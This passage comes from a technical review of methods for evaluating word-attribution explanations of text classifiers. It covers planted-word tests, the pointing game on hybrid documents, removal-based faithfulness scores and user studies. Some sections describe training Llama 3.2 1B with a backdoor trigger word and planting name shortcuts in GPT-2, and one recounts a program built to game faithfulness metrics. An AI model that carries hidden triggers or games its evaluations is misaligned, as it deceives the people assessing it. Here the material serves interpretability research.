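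The all-zero baseline gave exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests, probably because BERT normalises its embeddings before using them. Shrinking them all by the same factor then leaves the output unchanged. The gradients along the path differ only in size, so averaging them cannot change the ranking.

For the ordered pair in IMDB reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 44% with 100 altered copies to 70% with 1,000, but only to 71% with 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token, perhaps because the mask token doesn't appear in BERT's training for the classification task.

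These results come from one trained model per condition, so small differences may not be reliable. For the two-word shortcuts, the accuracy check shows that the model uses the pair, but not that both words deserve equal credit, so a method that ranks one of them much lower isn't necessarily wrong.

### Newer tests with planted evidence

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, extended the idea to a language model that writes text. They trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B to respond to any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character, and both always did so. One version still solved about half of a set of school maths problems, as the original model did, but the other, which was trained more aggressively, solved only 8%.

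On the aggressively trained version, word removal gave the trigger 100% of the attribution, Shapley sampling 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. Integrated gradients may do badly because its path runs through embeddings that do not correspond to any word. This test favors word removal, because the training taught the model to respond to the presence of one word, which is what word removal measures.

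On the other version, no method gave the trigger more than 8%, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why. If the model always produces the character when the trigger is present, removing other words should hardly matter. Before blaming the methods, a tester should delete the trigger and check that the score being explained falls, because the software may be explaining the wrong output even when the model's responses are perfect.

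Another part of the benchmark shows how a known answer can help find such errors. Lee and colleagues built a small model in which some inputs raise every class score equally, like the corner pixel in Wang and Wang's digit classifier. These inputs should therefore get no attribution when a method explains the probabilities. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9 on them. A misplaced normalisation step caused this, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

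In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as more natural cues. They put one name into some positive training reviews and another into some negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the reviews contained either name, but GPT-2 learned to rely on them. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" one lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and replacing it with the "positive" one lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

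The researchers then tested whether attribution methods scored the "negative" name higher than a random name in the same reviews, so a method that gives all names high scores gains nothing. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' method traces the output of the most influential attention heads back to individual words. It had an advantage because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these planted names.

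*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A BERT model that classifies the versions correctly must use at least some of the altered words. But the researchers marked every gendered word that predicts the label, without checking which ones each model used.

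Integrated gradients had the highest attribution share on every version of BERT, unlike in the test by Bastings and colleagues. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference, since even faint scores on other words count against a method here. No attribution method on BERT matched a keyword finder that measured how strongly each word was associated with the label in the data, without using the model.

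*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted six kinds of rule and tested six models. It introduced a useful safeguard by scoring KernelSHAP and other methods only on cases in which the model had followed the rule. Its weakness is a small sample of six cases per model and rule. Each rule therefore has at most 36 cases, and an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±13 points.

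Some controlled tests lack known evidence in this sense. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses two-segment texts, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed to answer a question. The marks therefore do not depend on the model under test.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary text?

These results only partly apply to ordinary text. An artificial word is unusually easy to find because it is rare, always means the same thing and determines the label by itself. In an ordinary review, the evidence may be spread over a dozen mild words that modify one another. Performance can fall quickly even with artificial words. Bastings and colleagues found that, on the LSTM, gradient times input identified the single word in every IMDB review but had a precision of only 35% when the word's meaning depended on another word.

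Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method cannot find one decisive word in a model that has learned to depend on that word, there is little reason to trust the method with subtler evidence. Passing shows only that a method can handle the easy case.

The actor names are a better guide to ordinary text because they are real words and the model still uses the rest of the review. GPT-2 gave the right answer in 54% of positive reviews despite the misleading name. This also makes the correct ranking of words less certain, since the name affects the model's accuracy but a strong opinion could matter more in any particular review. Eshuijs and colleagues were therefore right to compare planted names with random ones instead of requiring the planted name to rank first.

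Their check on reviews without planted names is also encouraging, though limited. Their method found words such as "good" about as often as LIME did, and was better at finding the rating "4/10". Ratings like this are well suited to testing because a tester can change "4/10" to "8/10", measure how far the class score moves, and see whether the attribution method ranks the rating highly in the reviews where it mattered.

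Building a model by hand gives even more certainty about which words it uses, but moves further from ordinary text. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into transformers, so the researcher knows every step of the calculation. *Tracr* also warns that such models are simpler than trained ones and that results may not generalise. For someone choosing an attribution method, planting several kinds of shortcut in their own classifier and dataset is more useful than relying on a ranking from a very different model.

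### Cheaper checks for an ordinary hybrid test

Planting evidence requires training another model, which may be impractical or impossible, but two checks on the hybrids need only a few extra runs of the classifier.

The first check is to classify each fragment alone. Testers often filter out misclassified fragments already, but the example of the two dogs shows that this isn't enough. They should also record each fragment's score for the target class. If that class is electronics, the motorcyclist's question about a voltage regulator might be labeled "motorcycles" with 90% confidence, yet have a much higher electronics score than most motorcycle fragments. Replacing it with a less ambiguous fragment makes the marks more reliable.

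The second check extends the earlier sentence replacements by replacing all the marked fragments at once to see whether the prediction changes. Replacements should resemble the originals, as in the actor experiment, where the random names matched the planted ones in length and gender. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) similarly replaces the highlighted words with fluent alternatives, so that the altered text stays close to what the model normally processes.

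The two checks work best together.

| Do the marked fragments get the target label alone? | Does replacing them change the prediction? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model relied on them, so the marks are reasonable |
| Yes | No | Other fragments were enough, so a miss may be faithful |
| No | Yes | Their effect depends on the rest of the text |
| No | No | The marks are probably wrong for this hybrid |

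Classifying each fragment of a ten-fragment hybrid alone and trying three sets of replacements takes 13 runs, compared with the 3,000 that LIME used in the planted-word experiments. It is best to report pointing-game accuracy both for all the hybrids and for those in the first row of the table. If a method does much better on the first-row hybrids, unreliable marks probably caused some of its misses, although clearer texts may also be easier to explain.

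## Comparing the result with word removal and user studies

Replacing the marked fragments of a hybrid tests the marks rather than the attribution method. Researchers can test a method without marks by removing the words it ranks highest and recording how the classifier's output changes, or by showing people the explanation and measuring what they can do with it. The same method can rank first on one of these tests and last on another.

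### Masking the top words, or keeping only them

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures that are now widely used. Both start from the set R of a method's top-ranked words and the probability p of the class the model predicted for the whole text x.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the top words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were enough by themselves.

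In this example with made-up probabilities, a classifier gives the hybrid "The soup was cold and bland. The dessert was superb." a 0.90 probability of being negative. Three attribution methods pick different words, and the tester masks each method's top two words or keeps only those two.

| Top two words | p, first masked | p, both masked | Comprehensiveness | p, only these kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
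| cold, bland | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| cold, superb | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| soup, and | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three methods score a hit in the pointing game, because "cold" and "soup" are both in the negative sentence. Word removal distinguishes between the methods. Masking "superb" makes the classifier more confident in "negative", and masking "soup" and "and" has almost no effect.

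A word-removal curve plots the probability against the number of words removed. The average drop in probability along the curve is called the area over the perturbation curve. It is (0.04 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.345 for the first method and about zero for the other two. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words.

They also compared these measures with human marks on seven datasets. Attention agreed best with the marks on five, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On film reviews, for instance, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187.

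### Damaged text and shifting scales

Both measures depend on how the classifier responds to corrupted text, a problem that hybrid documents largely avoid. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) argues that a model is unlikely to process a corrupted sentence the same way it processes the full one.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this. They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was whole, had lost its top-ranked words or consisted only of them. Their program passed whole texts to the original classifier and, for the others, output whatever probability gave the best score. On film reviews, this raised attention's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance on whole reviews. With the same trick, randomly chosen words scored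 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Such a program would have to be built deliberately, but the scores evidently depend on behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

Removal scores are also hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. These weights are exact attributions for both models, yet the average fall in output is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

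Real classifiers differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the best score any ranking of the words could achieve was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Rescaling often changed which model did better, but it mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model. The ordinary scores are probably good enough for comparing methods on a single classifier.

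### Three tests of the same detectors

Schoenegger and colleagues ran a pointing game, a word-removal test and a user study on the same three detectors of machine-written text. They used 305 answers, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, to questions about medicine, finance and computing. Two of the detectors were RoBERTa models, one trained on ChatGPT's answers and the other on text from the older GPT-2. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training examples.

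The researchers compared LIME, Anchor and a version of SHAP that works on nested groups of words. Anchor searches for a rule that should hold for at least 75% of altered copies of the text, such as "if the text contains 'delve', the detector outputs 'machine'". In the pointing game, a rule can earn a fraction of a hit, as described earlier.

The table gives pointing-game accuracy on hybrid documents.

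| Detector (accuracy on ordinary texts) | SHAP | Anchor | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ChatGPT (99%) | .812 | .681 | .605 | .635 |
| RoBERTa, GPT-2 (92%) | .631 | .492 | .402 | .484 |
| DetectGPT (74%) | .635 | .596 | .631 | .577 |
| Average | .692 | .589 | .546 | .565 |

On average, SHAP was significantly better than Anchor, and Anchor was significantly better than random scores (p < 0.05 for both). LIME did slightly worse than random scores, but not significantly (p = 0.143).

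SHAP's lead is large enough to trust, though its average score is only 0.29 after correction for chance. Anchor's lead of 2.4 points over random scores is less certain, because the margin of error on its average would be about ±3 points if each detector had about as many hybrids as there were original texts. For the GPT-2 detector, the paper reports p = 0.003 for a lead of 0.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of that size.

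Random pointing also scored oddly low with the same detector, at 48.4%, when it normally scores above 50% in a two-class test. The detector's output therefore had little connection with how much of each hybrid was human-written. The jumps between sentences may have led it to classify most hybrids as human. If so, the marks were poor, and LIME's 40.2% is weak evidence against LIME.

### When random words work as well

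For the word-removal test, the researchers masked words in the ordinary texts. The detectors together had made 810 correct predictions and 105 wrong ones. When a prediction was correct, masking the most important words should quickly make the detector wrong.

With fewer than ten words masked, accuracy fell slightly faster for LIME than for SHAP. At ten words, it had fallen by 50.4 points for SHAP, 46.9 for LIME and 28.3 for Anchor. LIME came last in the pointing game but performed about as well as SHAP here. Anchor's smaller drop is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because its rules are meant to find words that are enough to keep the output the same, not the words with the largest effect.

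But masking ten random words lowered accuracy by 51.2 points, as much as masking SHAP's top ten, so at ten words the test cannot distinguish a good explanation from a random choice of words. Random replacements made texts look more human to these detectors. If masking does the same, it could flip nearly every machine-written text to "human" and leave the human ones alone. With roughly equal numbers of each, accuracy would drop to about 50% whichever words the tester masked, which is consistent with the size of the fall.

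For the 105 wrong predictions, masking the selected words should correct the output. Masking Anchor's words did so every time, compared with 75.1% of cases for random words, 62.3% for SHAP's and 57.3% for LIME's. However, about 80 of the 105 cases must come from DetectGPT, the least accurate detector.

### What the users could do

The user study had 36 participants with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one method applied to one detector.

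1. Participants saw a set of texts with the detector's decisions.
2. They predicted the detector's decisions on a second set.
3. They saw explanations for the first set and rated them.
4. They predicted the decisions on the second set again.

The texts came in matched pairs with similar explanations, so that anything learned from the first set could apply to the second. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale for the statement that the explanation shows why the detector made its decision.

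| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .755 | .778 | 0.551 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | .694 | .699 | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| LIME | .741 | .644 | 0.006 | 3.60 |

Users rated LIME highest on this and two similar statements, yet became almost 10 points worse at predicting the detector's output after seeing LIME's explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may partly explain the ratings, since LIME showed ten words and SHAP coloured every word. They advise against giving untrained users any of these combinations of method and detector, but consider SHAP useful for exploring a model or dataset. Their advice about untrained users seems right, since no method clearly helped and one probably did harm.

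These percentages come from only 216 judgements per method, with twelve people each judging 18 texts. SHAP's gain was five more correct answers. Its p-value is consistent with about 45 answers having changed between right and wrong. If that many did change, a gain of less than about 7 percentage points would not have been significant. The study therefore cannot rule out a modest but worthwhile benefit from SHAP.

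LIME's decline is better supported. However, the test treats all 216 judgements as independent, although each person made 18 of them, so a few confused participants could have a large effect. Accuracy fell for all three detectors, but not significantly for any one (p = 0.057, 0.134 and 0.359). The study had no group that repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so it cannot show how much of any change came from trying again.

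SHAP, Anchor and LIME ranked in the same order in the pointing game and in the change in users' accuracy. As in the question-answering study, however, three methods are too few for this agreement to mean much.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, found LIME much more helpful, but they gave people a different task. Participants saw only the three top-ranked pieces of a text and guessed its class. Scores ran from −1 for a confident answer that differed from the model's prediction to 1 for a confident answer that matched it. LIME averaged about 0.70 on both product reviews and scientific abstracts, while LRP's top words averaged 0.13 and 0.26 respectively. Guessing the class of the text being explained is easier than predicting the model's behaviour on a new text, and most people know which words are typical of a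 bad review, while few know what makes a text look machine-written.

In another of their tasks, participants compared explanations from two classifiers and chose the more reasonable one. On product reviews, no method was significantly better than random words at helping them spot the worse classifier, not even LIME, which had succeeded at justifying predictions.

### What a hit leaves out

The pointing game doesn't test whether a method picks the right word within a fragment. In an example from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, a convolutional network classified a lukewarm review of kitchen tongs as positive, and LRP's three top words were "are", "not" and "6". Yet LRP was one of the most consistent methods in the 2018 hybrid tests, where words like these could count as hits. A person may need the surrounding words even when the method has found the right place. Showing short phrases instead of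 single words raised LRP's score for justifying predictions from 0.13 to 0.26 on product reviews and from 0.26 to 0.44 on abstracts.

The pointing game also tests only the top-ranked word, so the method that ranked "superb" second in the soup example was not penalized for that. Removal curves and attribution share both take lower-ranked words into account.

Interactions between words complicate most tests because each word gets only one score. Suppose either "cold" or "bland" is enough for a full score of 1. Removing one word changes nothing, so by that standard each should score 0, but removing both lowers the score by 1. No pair of word scores can match all three results. Edin and colleagues show that such interactions also limit removal scores. The highest possible average fall was 0.6 for a model that needs at least one input from each of two pairs to get its full score, and 0.925 for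 a similar model that needs both inputs in each pair.

A single run of the game doesn't measure stability either. Schoenegger and colleagues explained each text five times and measured agreement between the explanations on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SHAP scored 0.695, Anchor 0.160 and LIME 0.136. This comparison favours SHAP because it always gives the same answer for the two RoBERTa detectors. But SHAP also did best when the researchers slightly changed the text without changing the prediction, scoring 0.596 against 0.394 for LIME and 0.210 for Anchor.

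Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, propose further properties to measure, including three that a method could lack even if it scored 100% in the pointing game. The first is whether the gap between a word's scores for different classes indicates how confident the model is. The other two concern consistency. Explanations should be similar when two copies of a model process a text in similar ways internally, and when one model processes two texts in similar ways.

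### Do evaluation measures agree?

Current toolkits mostly measure things other than pointing. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python toolkit for text classifiers that does not include the pointing game. It measures faithfulness with "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which disturb words to different degrees instead of deleting them, and with two curves that track performance as the top words are removed. It also measures agreement with human marks and how concentrated the scores are. In a test on film reviews, DeepLIFT was the most faithful method overall, SHAP agreed best with people, and integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations.

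Even measures of the same property can disagree about which attribution method is best. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranked four explanations of a model's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came last on sufficiency but first on another measure, the share of words that the tester must remove to change the prediction. Word removal, used as an explanation method, came first on sufficiency and last on the other measure.

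Chan and colleagues then counted how often each of six measures gave a real explanation a better score than random numbers. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, which is a reason to use them over the rest. This is an easy test, though, because a measure can separate real explanations from random numbers and still be a poor guide to which of two serious methods is better.

More recent results are mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests models that read scanned or formatted documents, reports strong correlations between the rankings from several faithfulness measures, including sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve, but two other measures did not correlate with the rest at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier evidence of weak correlations and recommends reporting several measures, along with any disagreements between them.

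*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the disagreement need not come from noise. In its example, a model's score is 20 with four features present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between these drops and the scores an explanation assigns to the features.

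| Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one of the measures. The first perfectly describes the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features are almost useless without the rest, because the first feature has most of its effect in combination with the others. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims about the model. "These words are enough for the output" and "these words are necessary for the output" can't both be the general definition of a faithful explanation, so the tester has to decide which claim the explanation should support.

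### Which tests to pair

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the choice with a letter that gives a loan applicant two reasons for a refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect fairly, giving 2 to each factor, so the letter lists missed payments and enquiries. But this is a poor guide to what the applicant should check, because correcting an error in either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, while correcting one of the listed entries would lower it by at most 3.

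A hybrid-document test works best alongside a test with a different weakness. The pairings below are based on the evidence above and on the tests with planted words.

| Purpose | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence for one class among evidence for others | Pointing game on hybrids | Comprehensiveness on ordinary texts |
| Finding accidental cues in a classifier | Planted words | Replacing the top words with fluent alternatives |
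| Showing a whole heat map | Attribution share | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Telling someone what to correct or change | Changing each factor alone | Changing factors together |
| Helping people predict a model | Users' predictions on new texts, with a control group | A faithfulness test on the same texts |
| Comparing explanations across models | Pointing-game accuracy corrected for chance | Rescaled removal scores |

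Every removal test should include removing random words as a baseline. If this does as much damage as removing the top-ranked words, as it did with the detectors, the tester should remove fewer words or use gentler replacements before comparing methods. When the pointing game and word removal disagree about a text, trying several replacements for the top word, as in the "Kolstad" example, can help show whether the label or the method was wrong.
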